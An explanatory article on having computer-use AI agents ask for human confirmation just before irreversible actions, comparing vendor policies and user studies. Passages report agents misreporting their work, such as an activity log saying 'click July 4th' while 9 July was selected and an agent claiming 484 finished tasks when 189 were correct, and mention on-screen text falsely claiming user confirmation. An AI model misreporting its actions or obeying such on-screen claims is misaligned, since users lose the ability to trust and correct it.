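# Asking for human confirmation just before an AI agent takes an irreversible action

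## What it means to confirm at the point of risk

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking actions in software, not only by answering in text. Some agents open a browser or a desktop program and click, type and scroll as a person would, which developers call computer use. Such an agent can order groceries, send email, delete files or publish a post on someone's behalf, and some of those actions are hard or impossible to undo. One common safeguard is point-of-risk confirmation, in which the agent does the harmless preparation alone and asks the person just before the step that takes effect. The agent's message asking for approval is a confirmation prompt, and what the person first told the agent to do is the instruction.

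### How a computer-use agent works

The model at the centre of the agent never touches the computer. It takes in text and images and produces text, and some of that text consists of requests to act. An ordinary program around the model, which developers call the harness, carries the requests out. The loop has five steps in OpenAI's *Computer use*, a developer guide from the company that makes ChatGPT:

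1. The harness sends the model a task.
2. The model returns a list of actions, and the harness reads it.
3. The harness runs the actions in order.
4. The harness takes a screenshot and sends it back to the model.
5. The two repeat this until the model returns no more actions.

The model can request small actions: a click, a double click, a scroll, a drag, a pointer movement, a key press, some typing, a wait or a screenshot. There is no "buy" or "send" action. The model can make a purchase with a left click at certain coordinates, the same kind of action it uses to open a menu.

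A pause for human approval has to go between the second step and the third, while the harness holds a request that it has not yet run. This is slightly awkward because one turn can contain several actions, such as typing a name and then clicking a button, so the harness may have to stop partway through the list. Placing the pause is harder still when the model writes a short script to operate the browser, the method OpenAI recommends for its GPT-6 Astra model. A single script can fill in an order form and submit it before the next screenshot arrives.

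### Commit points and irreversible actions

Most of what an agent does, such as opening pages, sorting lists and filling in fields, changes nothing outside its workspace. If the person closes the window, there is usually nothing to repair. The commit point is the step at which an action takes effect outside the workspace and the person can no longer simply abandon it. An irreversible action is one that nobody can undo, or that takes considerable effort, expense or someone else's cooperation to undo.

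An action can pass a commit point and still be fairly easy to reverse. Reversibility comes in degrees:

- An email draft has not passed a commit point at all. The person deletes it and that's the end of it.
- An order that the shop will cancel free of charge has passed one, but a click undoes it for as long as the shop's offer stands.
- A sent email sits in someone else's inbox. The sender can apologise, or ask the recipient to delete it, but cannot make anyone unread it.
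- A deleted backup may do no visible harm on the day. What the person has lost is the means of undoing some later accident, and if the original has already gone, there may be nothing left to restore.

OpenAI graded actions in a similar way when it wrote the rules for Operator, the browser agent it launched in January 2025. The *Operator System Card* (2025), its safety report for the launch, lists two criteria: how much harm an action could do and how easily someone could reverse it. OpenAI counted 8 of the 13 errors in a trial of 100 tasks as reversible within a few minutes. The other 5 included an email to the wrong recipient and a medication reminder with the wrong date. Being able to undo an action helps only if someone notices the error in time. Anyone can correct a reminder in seconds, but they have to notice the wrong date before the day they need the medicine.

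Suppose a traveller tells an agent to book a double room in Lisbon for the nights of 14 and 15 May, at no more than €150 a night, using her name, her email address and the card saved on her account. She has already signed in to the travel site. The agent needs about twelve steps, some of which take several turns of the loop.

| Step | What the agent does | If the traveller stops it after this step |
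|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opens the travel site | Nothing to undo |
| 2 | Enters the city and the dates | Nothing to undo |
| 3 | Runs the search | Nothing to undo |
| 4 | Filters the results by price | Nothing to undo |
| 5 | Opens several hotel pages and compares them | Nothing to undo |
| 6 | Picks a hotel, a room and a rate | Nothing to undo |
| 7 | Opens the booking form | Nothing to undo |
| 8 | Types her name and email address | No booking, but the site may have her details |
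| 9 | Enters an arrival time and declines breakfast | As after step 8 |
| 10 | Selects the saved card | As after step 8; no charge yet |
| 11 | Checks the summary page | As after step 8; no charge yet |
| 12 | Clicks "Book and pay" | The hotel has a booking and she has paid |

Step 12 is the commit point for the traveller's money, but the one for her personal details comes earlier, at step 8. OpenAI counts typing sensitive data into a form as transmission, presumably because a web page can transmit what someone types before they press any button, and it lists contact information as sensitive. The traveller had already told the agent to use her name and email address for the booking. This is pre-approval, which means the instruction itself gives permission and the agent need not ask again.

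How irreversible step 12 is depends on step 6. Suppose the hotel offers the room at €280 with free cancellation until 12 May, or at €240 with no refund. The final click is the same in both cases, but at the €240 rate she can't get her money back if she changes her mind.

### The rule

Under the heading "Confirm at the point of risk", OpenAI tells developers: "Don't ask for confirmation before starting the task if safe progress is still possible." It says the agent should ask "immediately before the next risky action".

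In the hotel example, the agent works through eleven steps without interrupting anyone. Then, on the summary page, before pressing the button, it asks whether to book this room at this hotel for 14 and 15 May, for €280 on the saved card, with free cancellation until 12 May. OpenAI wants a confirmation prompt to explain the action, the risk and how the agent will apply the data or the change. The agent has all of that on the screen by step 11, though it had almost none of it at step 1.

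In two examples from the Operator system card, the agent does all the work except the last click, then asks for confirmation, so the person can look at the work first. In one, the agent has written an email requesting a password reset and asks whether to send it. In the other, it has selected every message under a Gmail label and asks before deleting them.

It makes sense to ask the traveller to confirm before the agent pays, even though she told it to book a hotel room and pay for it, because she had not seen which room when she gave that instruction. OpenAI puts financial transactions among the actions that always need confirmation at the time. For some other actions pre-approval is enough, and a few require a hand-off, in which the person performs the step herself.

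The word "next" in the rule also matters because a task can contain several risky actions, and the agent should stop at each one as it comes up. However, OpenAI lets the agent group several actions into one prompt if they are all imminent and well defined. If the travel site sells an airport transfer on the same summary page as the room, one prompt can cover both, but not a restaurant the agent might find afterwards. The permission must also come directly from the user. A banner on the travel site that reads "guest has already confirmed" doesn't count as confirmation, since OpenAI tells developers to treat everything on the screen as untrusted.

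### Other places to put the check

A developer could have the agent ask for approval at the start, when it proposes to search for rooms, choose a suitable one and pay for it. But the traveller would be agreeing only to a description, because neither she nor the agent would know the hotel, the price or the cancellation terms yet.

The developer could instead ask at every step, which in the hotel example means twelve prompts. Seven of them are for steps she could abandon without losing anything, and most of the rest are for details she has already settled. OpenAI publishes sample code that does something close to this. It prints each script the model writes and runs it only if the person types "yes". The company describes this as a conservative demonstration and tells developers that a production system must enforce rules for particular actions. The sample also shows that "every step" is hard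 to define once the agent writes code, because one script can perform many actions. The person approves a block of text and has to spot the payment inside it.

Inspecting the result afterwards takes less effort than either. At the €280 rate, the traveller can read the booking email the next morning, see that the agent chose the wrong dates, and cancel. At the €240 rate, she would discover the mistake only after she had lost the money. This check can be combined with the final confirmation, and OpenAI recommends both. In its booking demo for developers, the software fills in a fictional reservation, asks for approval before submitting it, and then checks the saved fields.

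Agents also pause to ask what the user prefers, which is easy to confuse with confirmation. *Morae* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent for blind and low-vision people that pauses when several options fit the instruction equally well. The paper's example is a request for the cheapest sweetened sparkling water on a site that sells three flavours at the same price. For the hotel, a pause like that would come at step 6 to find out what the traveller prefers, whereas the pause before step 12 is to get her permission.

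### Where the rule came from

The practice of asking for confirmation just before a risky action is older than the phrase "point of risk". OpenAI released its agent Operator on 23 January 2025 and wrote in the launch announcement, *Introducing Operator* (2025), that the agent should ask for approval before finalising any significant action, such as submitting an order or sending an email. In the system card published the same day, OpenAI defined the actions that need confirmation as those that "affect the state of the world". For logins and payment details, Operator handed the browser to the user instead of only asking for approval. This account relies on OpenAI's own documents.

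Three days later, and a year before the guide, a more precise wording appeared from outside the company. In *ChatGPT Operator system prompt*, Willison (2025) posted a text that Johann Rehberger had obtained. Willison presented it as Operator's system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model ahead of anything the user types. Under these instructions, the agent should ask for final confirmation before the last step of any task with external side effects, but not "before adding items to a cart, or other intermediate steps".

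The same passage appears in the appendix of the Morae paper. Peng and colleagues put it into the agent they used for a field study, so that the agent would not place orders or delete documents unasked. They credit the passage to a GitHub account named wunderwuzzi23 and do not name Operator as its origin, so the link to Operator comes from Willison's post. OpenAI did not publish the text, so we can only infer that Operator ran on exactly these words. The inference is fairly safe, because the behaviour they prescribe matches what OpenAI published that week.

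OpenAI kept explicit confirmation when it moved Operator to its o3 model later in 2025, according to that version's system card. Until March 2026, the company trained a single confirmation policy into the model. For GPT-5.4, it instead trained the model to follow a written policy, with platform rules for high-risk actions and further rules that each developer can supply. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the company made this change because it can correct a written policy quickly if it finds a problem, and because developers can adapt the policy to their own products.

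The phrase "point of risk" appears in a copy of the developer guide archived in June 2026. The guide doesn't date the phrase, which may be older. OpenAI also doesn't trace the rule back to Operator, so that link is again an inference, based on the same company giving the same advice about timing. The wording changed from "the final step", which suggests one commit point at the end of the task, to "the next risky action", which can come anywhere and more than once. The rules for some actions also changed. Under the 2025 text, the agent had to ask before moving files, and the user had to take over for CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to tell people from programs. Under the 2026 guide, the agent can move files based on the instruction alone, and it can solve a CAPTCHA if it asks first.

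An archived copy from 23 November 2026 keeps the same rule and adds a passage before it. OpenAI now tells developers to apply the rule in the application and the execution environment, because "the model's request to act is not user permission". The harness should check permission before it executes anything, and in a batch of actions it should stop before the first one that needs confirmation. If the person declines, the application must tell the model which actions ran and which did not. Instructions to the model remain useful, but only as a complement to these controls. In the June copy, OpenAI had offered the rule mainly as design advice and as wording to paste into the agent's instructions. The documents show the rule as trained habit, then written policy, then code, but OpenAI does not present these stages as parts of one plan.

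## Why ask at the last step, and when to ask earlier

Several arguments support waiting until the last step to ask, some better than others. A serious argument against waiting comes from research on how long people take to find and repair an agent's mistakes.

### The case for the last step

If the traveller approves the booking before the agent has searched, she is approving only a description. This argument only rules out asking before step 6, where the agent picks the room. A prompt at that point could show her nearly everything on the summary page. The summary page is still the better place to ask, because details can change in between. The agent may select a different rate on the form, or the site may add a city tax, and she should approve the amount she will be charged.

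The agent's own mistakes are a stronger reason to wait. Suppose a task takes ten steps and the agent gets each one right 95% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that it gets all ten right is 0.95 to the power of ten, or about 60%. This is a rough guide, because real mistakes are not independent. An agent that misreads a date format, for example, will probably misread it again. A traveller who gives permission at the start cannot catch any of these mistakes, because the agent hasn't made them yet.

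*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026) reports this happening in tests of commercial agents on a travel task. In one run, the agent's activity list read "click July 4th", but the screenshot showed 9 July selected. A user asked to confirm the dates at the outset would have approved a stay from 4 July, and the agent then selected the wrong date.

A final confirmation doesn't make the agent more accurate, so the 60% doesn't change, but it gives the person a chance to find the mistake before paying for it. She can catch only what she can see. The summary page shows wrong dates, but not a better hotel that the agent scrolled past at step 5. Even with the whole history open, people in Zhou and colleagues' first study missed an existing error in 5 of 40 trials. Two of the five were hotel bookings, a task in which the agent sometimes chose a slightly more expensive hotel with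 better transport links, and it was hard to say whether that counted as a mistake.

People also cite the number of prompts as a reason to ask at the last step, but this gives it only a small advantage over asking once at the start. Either way, the user gets one prompt instead of twelve, which is less trouble, and people pay more attention to prompts when they are rare. Asking at the last step saves slightly more prompts because some tasks never get that far. If no double room in Lisbon costs under €150 on those nights, the agent reports this and there is nothing to approve.

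Finally, a traveller who says no on the summary page loses almost nothing, which is probably the best argument for asking at the last step. The travel site may already have her contact details, and the agent has spent a few minutes on the hotel search. The loss is greater when an agent has worked for half an hour on a wrong assumption.

### What it costs to find an error late

Zhou and colleagues started from this complaint. They asked eight people to supervise three existing agents on five tasks: planning a trip, filling a grocery cart, turning invoices into a spreadsheet, editing an image and playing the cooking game Overcooked. The participants checked every step on the first task, but looked only after the agent had finished on the other four.

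Seven of the eight participants disliked checking only at the end. One complained that the results were so far from what they wanted that the run was a waste of time. But checking everything was no better, and another said, "I'd rather do it myself."

The participants dealt with mistakes in much the same way whatever the task. They first compared the final screen with what they had wanted (confirmation). If it was wrong, they read the history from the beginning until they found the first bad step (diagnosis). They then told the agent what to do instead (correction) and waited while it redid everything from that step on. All 40 trials included confirmation, 35 went on to diagnosis, and 33 to correction.

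This cycle gives a way to calculate when a check is worth the interruption. Suppose the user has verified everything up to step $i$, and the next check comes after step $j$. If every step takes the same time to inspect and to redo, Zhou and colleagues' formula for the expected time from there to the end of the task comes to:

$$T[i,j] = t_{\text{confirm}} + P_{\text{ok}}\,V[j] + \sum_{m=i+1}^{j} P_m\Big((m-i)\,t_{\text{diagnose}} + t_{\text{correct}} + (j-m+1)\,t_{\text{redo}} + V[m-1]\Big)$$

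$V[j]$ stands for the expected time after step $j$ if the system places all later checks as well as it can. It is zero once the user has verified the last step. The rest of the formula works as follows:

- $t_{\text{confirm}}$ is the time the user takes to look at the current state and decide whether it is right. She spends this at every check, whatever she finds.
- $P_{\text{ok}}\,V[j]$ covers the case in which she finds nothing wrong. $P_{\text{ok}}$ is the chance that the agent got every step since $i$ right, which is the product of the success rates of those steps.
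- The sum covers the case in which something is wrong, with one entry for each step $m$ where the first mistake could be. $P_m$ is the chance that the agent got everything before $m$ right and then got $m$ wrong. The user inspects $m-i$ steps to find the mistake, explains the correction, and waits while the agent repeats steps $m$ to $j$. The last step she knows to be good is then $m-1$, so the count starts again from there.

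In this model, once the agent makes a mistake, every later state is wrong until the user steps in.

The system uses dynamic programming to find the best schedule of checks, working backward from the last step. There is always a check after that step. The system calculates the expected time with one step left, uses that to compare the options with two steps left, and continues back to the start. At each point it stores the best place for the next check. If a correction changes the agent's plan, the system recalculates the schedule for the remaining steps.

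The last two steps of the paper's five-step example are enough to show the trade-off. The agent gets each of these steps right 85% of the time, and confirming, diagnosing and redoing each take one unit of time per step. Zhou and colleagues leave out correction time when deciding where to place checks, because the user has to explain the fix no matter when she finds the mistake.

With only the final step left, the user spends 1 unit on the check. There is a 15% chance that she then spends 1 on diagnosis and 1 on the redo before starting over. The expected total is therefore $T = 1 + 0.15(2 + T)$, which gives 1.53 units.

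With two steps left and one check at the end, the first step has a 15% chance of being wrong. Diagnosing that takes 1 unit and redoing takes 2, and then she starts over. The chance that only the second step is wrong is 12.75%. Diagnosing that takes 2 units and redoing takes 1, followed by the 1.53 units from before. So $T = 1 + 0.15(3 + T) + 0.1275(3 + 1.53)$, which gives about 2.39 units.

If she checks after each step instead, $T = 1 + 0.85 \times 1.53 + 0.15(2 + T)$, which gives about 3.06, or 2.96 if she switches to the better schedule after a mistake. Both are higher than with the single check. The extra check adds a unit almost every time and saves one only in the 28% of runs where one of the two steps goes wrong. Zhou and colleagues' solver also skips the check between these two steps.

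So in the model, extra checks are worth adding when the agent is unreliable and there is a lot of work to lose. In a simulated image-editing task of 16 steps, the solver placed a check after nearly every step when the agent's success rate per step was 70% or lower. Above 80%, the number of checks fell quickly, and at 99% only the check at the end remained.

Zhou and colleagues then compared their schedule with a single check at the end, in an experiment with 48 people. They simulated the agent so that its speed and mistakes were the same under both conditions. Each person supervised it twice each on shopping, image editing and Overcooked, and did one more trial without errors. The agent's accuracy per step was 87.5% on the 8-step shopping task, 91% on the 12-step image editing task and 93% on the 16-step Overcooked task. At those rates, an agent finishes a whole task without a mistake about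 a third of the time.

Intermediate checks cut the average time by 13.54%, from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds. Of the 48 participants, 39 (81%) preferred intermediate checks, 7 preferred the single check and 2 had no preference. The time saved depended on when the agent made its mistake. Intermediate checks cut the time by about 29% for early mistakes and about 2% for mistakes in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% for late ones.

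These results are decent for the setting, but it favours early checks in two ways. Six of each person's seven trials contained a planted mistake, so the experiment mostly measures how much time people save when something has already gone wrong. The measured time also included the time participants spent waiting, and the agent's execution accounted for 78% of the total. Someone who makes lunch while the agent runs loses less when it has to redo a step, and minds each interruption more. This would move the checks further apart, as slower confirmations and quicker redos both do in Zhou and colleagues' simulations.

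### Before or after the commit point

The disagreement here is smaller than it seems, because "checking at the end" can mean two things. In the experiment's baseline, the user inspects the result after the agent finishes the task. For the hotel, that would mean reading the booking email after step 12, whereas point-of-risk confirmation comes before that step.

The difference doesn't matter much in the tasks that Zhou and colleagues tested. An image can be edited again, and their simulated shopping agent only added items to a cart. They assume the agent can redo any step, so their formula counts only the user's time.

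Now suppose that the last step in the two-step example is the click on "Book and pay". By the calculation, it is best to check once, after the payment, because adding a check before it takes longer on average. That is sensible if repeating the click takes one unit of time. But at the non-refundable rate, repeating it could cost the traveller €240, and the formula has no term for that loss.

A rough calculation shows how much that omission matters. With eleven steps before the payment and 95% accuracy at each, the agent reaches the summary page with something wrong about 43% of the time. If a quarter of those mistakes would make the booking useless, and the traveller notices half of the ones that would, reading the summary page saves her about €13 on average and takes perhaps half a minute. The assumptions are invented, and a better agent would make the saving smaller. But the check is worth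 her time unless she is in quite a hurry, and the possible loss is much larger for an action such as deleting the only copy of a file.

Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this limit and say that future versions should account for fees for changing a wrong flight, emails sent to the wrong person and permanently deleted files. They also suggest mandatory checkpoints for high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent appears to be. Their study is therefore not evidence for or against asking before the commit point. It does show that when an agent makes a mistake near the beginning, waiting for a final check to discover it can waste the work done in between.

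### What to settle earlier

Many early mistakes are misunderstandings about what the person wants, and a confirmation prompt on the summary page is a poor place to clear them up. OpenAI advises against asking for confirmation early, but in its June 2026 guide it also says that a practical harness usually includes a way for the agent to ask a clarifying question when it cannot continue without the user.

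In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly such a question loses its value. They took 84 tasks with one piece of information missing from the instruction and supplied it at a fixed point in the run, in a message written as if the user had just remembered it. Their score is the chance that an agent succeeds at least once in three attempts. The table gives the results for a set of short tool-use tasks, first where the agent didn't know what it was supposed to produce (the goal), then where it didn't know which data to use (the input).

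| When the agent got the missing information | Goal missing | Input missing |
|---|---|---|
| In the instruction | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| 10% of the way through | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| 30% | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| 50% | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| 70% | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| 90% | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.33 |

These tasks took 6 to 20 actions, so 10% of the way through means around the first or second action. An agent that learned the goal at that point did almost as well as one that knew it from the start. By 70%, an agent that learned the goal did about as well as one that was never told. Information about inputs stayed useful somewhat longer, probably because agents can find some of it by looking around.

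The result about the goal comes from one of the three benchmarks and fairly few tasks. The data also don't fully support the claim in the paper's abstract that asking about anything after the midpoint is worse than never asking. Agents that received information about the goal late did about as well as they would have without it. On code-repair tasks, agents that learned of a missing rule 90% of the way through scored 0.68, against 0.56 for agents that never learned of it.

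Agents don't time these questions well on their own. In 300 further sessions on simulated office tasks, GPT-5.2 asked a question in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. These are older models, so the exact rates may not hold for current ones.

#### Agreeing on a plan

An agent can settle things early by showing the user a plan. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype in which the agent writes its plan as a short list of steps in ordinary language. The user can edit the list or ask for changes, and the agent starts only when the user accepts the plan.

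Their example is a request to buy a charger for a Surface laptop. An agent might reasonably plan to look on Amazon, but the user may know that the official charger is sold only on Microsoft's site. The instruction isn't ambiguous, so the agent has no particular reason to ask, but the user can see the problem as soon as she reads the plan.

Mozannar and colleagues tested the system on 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark of research questions that need web browsing and file handling. Working alone, the agent answered 30.3% correctly. They also tested it with a second language model playing the user. When the simulated user had a human-written plan for each question, the agent answered 51.9% correctly and asked for help in only 10% of tasks. When the simulated user had no plan but ran on a stronger model, the agent answered 42.6% correctly.

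It is hard to say how much of this came from agreeing on a plan, because the simulated user also helped when the agent got stuck and gave the final answer when the agent had none. In the 51.9% condition, the user gave the final answer in 18% of tasks. GAIA questions don't involve buying or sending anything, so the test measures how much the user's help improves answers, not how well it prevents harm.

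Their user study gives a better idea of what plans are good for. Each of the 12 participants ran three tasks at once: ordering a pizza, collecting tuna recipes in a file, and working out whether annual aquarium passes would save a family money. Seven edited plans to add their own preferences, and several found this easy. But ten also changed something while the agent was running, because they hadn't anticipated everything that would matter.

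A plan also contains very little of what the traveller needs to approve. The median plan had two steps on three of the four benchmarks that Mozannar and colleagues used. A plausible plan for Lisbon would be "find a suitable hotel" and "book it", with no price. Magentic-UI therefore asks for separate approval before irreversible actions, even after the user has accepted the plan.

#### Choosing between options

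The agent can't ask other questions until it has looked around. For example, it can't ask which of three equally cheap drinks someone prefers before it has found the drinks.

Peng and colleagues studied how often this comes up in everyday use. Four blind and low-vision people used a browser agent for a week and gave it 576 tasks that it could in principle have done. The agent reported finishing 484 of them, but had finished only 189 correctly. In 182 of the others, the problem was an unstated preference. In 107 of these, the instruction left out something essential, such as a travel date, and in the other 75, several options fitted equally well and the agent picked one. Follow-up interviews covered a sample of tasks, and in 95% of the ambiguous ones the participants had not realised there was a choice.

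A final confirmation might not have helped them. The question "Add this sparkling water for $4?" is accurate, but the person may well say yes without knowing there were two other flavours.

Peng and colleagues built Morae to pause at such points, and tested its timing on 256 tasks, half of which needed a pause. A pause counted as correct only if it came at exactly the right step, which on average was between the third and fourth of about five. Morae succeeded in 65.6% of the tasks that needed a pause, compared with 50.8% for OpenAI's Operator. A simpler version, which wrote its questions from the instruction and the first screen and reused them throughout, succeeded in 32.3%, which suggests that an agent needs to see the options before it can ask good questions.

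About 40% of the times Morae paused, it shouldn't have. On tasks that needed no pause, it succeeded 44.8% of the time, compared with 55.5% for Operator. Their overall success rates were close, at 55.2% for Morae and 53.1% for Operator.

Ten other blind and low-vision people then used Morae, Operator and a simpler agent called TaxyAI for tasks on a shopping site, a calendar and a document editor. With Morae they completed 5.5 tasks on average, against 3.9 with Operator and 2.6 with TaxyAI. They also made more choices that matched their preferences, 4.0 on average against 3.0 and 1.9. They took longer with Morae, at 129 seconds against 87 and 56.

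All ten participants preferred Morae, though the pauses are probably not the only reason. Morae also gave spoken and audible feedback that worked with their screen readers, while Operator showed them a remote browser as streamed images.

### Whether being asked defeats the purpose

When OpenAI released Operator, the news site Futurism objected that its confirmation prompts throw "a wrench into the premise" of an agent that acts on someone's behalf. A person who has to check the agent for mistakes can't walk away from the computer. OpenAI explained in the system card that confirmations let users keep visibility and control.

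That reply doesn't fully answer the objection, since someone who delegates a task is choosing to give up some control over it. A better reply is that the traveller can delegate the work without delegating the decision to spend her money. The agent can search, compare and fill in forms without her watching, and she only has to read one page when it has finished, which takes much less time than finding the hotel herself.

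The participants in the Magentic-UI study mostly made a similar distinction between actions that need approval and actions that don't. One told Mozannar and colleagues that watching the agent all the time "defeats the whole purpose". Six thought it unnecessary to approve adding items to a cart, but four specifically wanted to approve payments. Several felt more comfortable leaving the agent to run in the background because they knew it would stop for important actions. Futurism itself quotes an Operator user who was annoyed that the agent didn't ask for help when it clearly needed to.

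The objection is partly right, because a prompt only works if someone answers it. If the traveller is on a plane when it arrives, the room may be gone before she lands. She might reasonably prefer an agent that books any refundable room within her budget and lets her cancel later. With a non-refundable room, she would risk paying for one she doesn't want. The objection is also stronger for agents that make a lot of mistakes, because she has to check their work carefully, which reduces the saving.

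### Combining early questions with a final confirmation

The evidence supports having the agent ask at the start about anything that only the person knows and that would change the later steps. Along the way, it should ask when it finds options that the instruction doesn't decide between. It should ask again immediately before any step the person can't easily undo, and show her the actual details, even if she has already answered earlier questions. On a long task with an unreliable agent, a check or two in the first half is also worth adding, because a mistake there would spoil the most work.

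The traveller didn't say where in Lisbon she wants to stay. If she has a meeting on one side of the city, that affects the search from step 2 onwards, and the agent can't find out about the meeting from the travel site. So it should ask her before it begins. It doesn't need to show her a plan, because there is only one sensible way to do the task and she would approve it without learning anything.

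At step 6, her instruction allows either the refundable or the non-refundable rate. The agent should ask which she wants, because the right choice depends on how likely her trip is to change, and only she can judge that. She chooses the cheaper rate.

The agent then fills in the form without interrupting her, since a mistake in these few fields takes only a minute to fix. On the summary page, it stops for her confirmation. She chose the rate five steps ago, and the agent has handled the form since then. If the dates have changed to 15 and 16 May, this is her last chance to notice before she pays. If she says no, the agent only has to correct the form, because she settled the neighbourhood and the rate earlier.

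## Deciding which actions need confirmation

An agent can ask for confirmation just before a risky action only if someone has decided which actions are risky. Most developers list these actions. The lists differ a good deal, even in how they treat purchases, and a single word such as "delete" can cover both trivial and disastrous actions.

### Four questions about an action

Besides OpenAI's two criteria for Operator, harm and reversibility, it helps to ask who would suffer the harm, and whether the user has already authorised this exact action. A developer can put the questions in this order:

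1. What will the action change, and how bad would it be if the agent had made a mistake?
2. Who would bear the harm? A traveller can choose to risk her own €240. She has less right to take risks with her colleagues' phone numbers, and no prompt will reach them.
3. What would it cost to undo the action, and for how long will that be possible? Someone has to notice the mistake within that time.
4. Does the instruction cover this exact action, meaning this file, this recipient or this amount?

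The agent can go ahead with an action if any harm it caused would be small and easy to undo. Otherwise it should ask the user first, unless the user's instruction clearly covers the action. For the most serious actions, it should ask even if the instruction covers them, because the agent may be about to do something other than what the user authorised.

Suppose someone asks an agent to tidy a project folder. One file is temporary, and deleting it would only delay a program by a few seconds while it rebuilds the file the next time it starts. Another is the only copy of a signed contract. The agent would delete both with the same command, so it has to look for other copies to tell them apart. Even then, a folder named "backup" may hold an older version. If the agent can't verify that a good copy exists, it should assume there isn't one.

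An action can also do more than its name suggests. Cloudscape's *User authorized actions* (2025), design guidance from Amazon Web Services, gives the example of a user who wants to delete a "bucket", a container for files stored online. The assistant replies that a bucket must be empty before it can be deleted, so it will delete the files as well, and asks whether to proceed. The guidance has two levels of authorisation, based mainly on reversibility. Adding a label to a server needs only a simple approval, but deleting resources needs an additional confirmation.

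### OpenAI's three levels

OpenAI sorts actions mostly by name, into three levels:

- The user must take over for the final step of changing a password, and for getting past a safety barrier such as a browser's warning about an insecure site.
- The agent must ask at the time before it pays, sends or posts anything, deletes data, changes who has access to an account, installs new software, changes system settings such as a VPN, or takes a medical-care action. Solving a CAPTCHA and changing notification subscriptions are also on this list.
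- Pre-approval can be enough for logging in to a site the user asked to visit, uploading, moving or renaming files, passing an age check, accepting a browser's permission prompt, or sharing specific sensitive data. If the approval is missing or unclear, the agent asks just before the action.

Under these rules the agent asks before deleting the temporary file as well as the contract. The prompt for the temporary file is unnecessary, but the agent doesn't have to judge correctly whether another copy exists. A rule based on consequences would produce fewer prompts but depend more on the agent's judgment.

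Some of the placements are debatable. An upload can be impossible to undo, since the recipient may copy the file at once, yet OpenAI lets the agent go ahead without asking again if the user's instruction requested it. This makes sense for "upload my CV to this job application", because the user would learn nothing new from a second question. It makes less sense for "upload the sales figures" if the folder holds three spreadsheets and one of them lists customers' addresses. OpenAI's separate rule on sensitive data partly covers this case by requiring the user to have approved the specific use, but it only helps if the agent detects the sensitive data in the file.

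OpenAI wants the agent to ask every time before it changes notification settings, even though someone who unsubscribes from a newsletter by mistake can usually subscribe again in a minute. One argument for asking is that people are slow to notice when messages stop arriving. A customer who no longer gets fraud alerts from the bank might not find out for months. But if the user has named the newsletter and asked the agent to unsubscribe, asking again seems to add little.

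OpenAI lets developers supply their own confirmation rules, so a developer who disagrees with how an action is classified may be able to change it. As of March 2026, users did not yet have the same option.

### How other developers sort the same actions

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is stricter about some actions and looser about others. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, its browser agent may not make purchases, create accounts or permanently delete files and messages, whatever the user permits. For most other actions the user chooses a mode:

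- In "Manually approve", the agent asks before each action, or in the older side panel proposes a plan first and then asks only about sensitive steps.
- In "Automatically approve", the default in the newer panel, an automatic check blocks actions that look unsafe, and the agent sometimes asks.
- In "Skip all approvals", the agent doesn't pause and nothing checks its actions.

So Anthropic's agent can send an email without asking for confirmation, whereas OpenAI wants its agents to ask every time. Anthropic advises users to watch the agent closely, or switch to manual approval, when it handles money, important files or messages sent in their name. It also says that entering sensitive information needs explicit permission in every mode, which seems to conflict with its description of the third mode.

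Google has separate rules for its own browser agent and for developers who build on its models. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* says the user may have to take over to make a final payment, accept terms of service or create an account. The agent "aims to" ask before it sends messages, changes data, submits web forms or schedules events. Google also tells users they are responsible for mistakes, including unexpected purchases.

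Google's developer guide *Computer Use* includes sample instructions that follow the same timing as OpenAI's rule. The agent fills in the form or writes the message, then stops to ask before clicking "Send" or "Confirm Purchase". But it must also ask before logging in, downloading a file or accepting a cookie banner. An agent that followed these instructions literally while comparing prices on five shopping sites could stop five times to ask about cookie banners.

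Google's models also have built-in safety categories, and developers can switch some of them off. In the guide's example, a developer switches off the category for data modification so that an agent can archive old log files. That category also covers data sharing and deletion, so switching it off removes much more protection than the task requires.

Glean, a company that makes AI agents for workplaces, avoids most of this sorting. Its *Human-in-the-loop confirmations for write actions* defines a write as any action that creates or updates data in another system, and the agent pauses before every write, including drafts. In one example, the agent puts a status update in a new document and then posts the link in a project tracker. The user has to approve both steps, even though she could delete the document, while colleagues may see the post at once. Some sorting by risk remains, because the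 person who builds an agent can mark safe steps to run without confirmation.

The table compares the policies. A dash means that the developer doesn't mention the action.

| Action | OpenAI | Anthropic's browser agent | Google's Chrome agent | Google's developer guide | Glean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete a purchase | Asks | Never does it | Hands over | Asks | — |
| Send a message | Asks | Depends on the mode | Asks | Asks | Asks |
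| Write a draft | — | Depends on the mode | — | Goes ahead | Asks |
| Permanently delete a file | Asks | Never does it | Asks | Built-in check | — |
| Log in to a site | Pre-approval can be enough | Asks before typing sensitive details | Asks before using a saved password | Asks | — |
| Upload a file | Pre-approval can be enough | Depends on the mode | — | Asks | — |
| Create an account | — | Never does it | Hands over | Built-in check | — |

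None of these developers lets an agent complete a purchase on the user's instruction alone. They disagree more about logging in, probably because it changes nothing by itself but gives the agent access to everything in the account.

Some developers also use the website to decide whether an action needs confirmation. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) explains that Google's agent checks a list of sensitive sites and asks before opening one, such as a bank's. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome Safely*, its agent also asks before opening financial sites. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* describes a "watch mode" that requires the user to supervise the agent on certain sites. Going by website is crude, since most of what people do on a bank's website is harmless. But software can check a web address more reliably than it can work out what a button does,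 and the agent asks before it reads any private information.

### How specific a permission has to be

OpenAI's suggested instructions for agents allow an agent to share sensitive data without asking only if the user has already given "narrow, specific consent". The same standard is useful for other actions. "Book a hotel" leaves the agent to choose the hotel, the price and the cancellation terms, so it permits little more than a search. "Book this room for up to €180" leaves the agent almost nothing to choose if the dates and terms are already on the screen.

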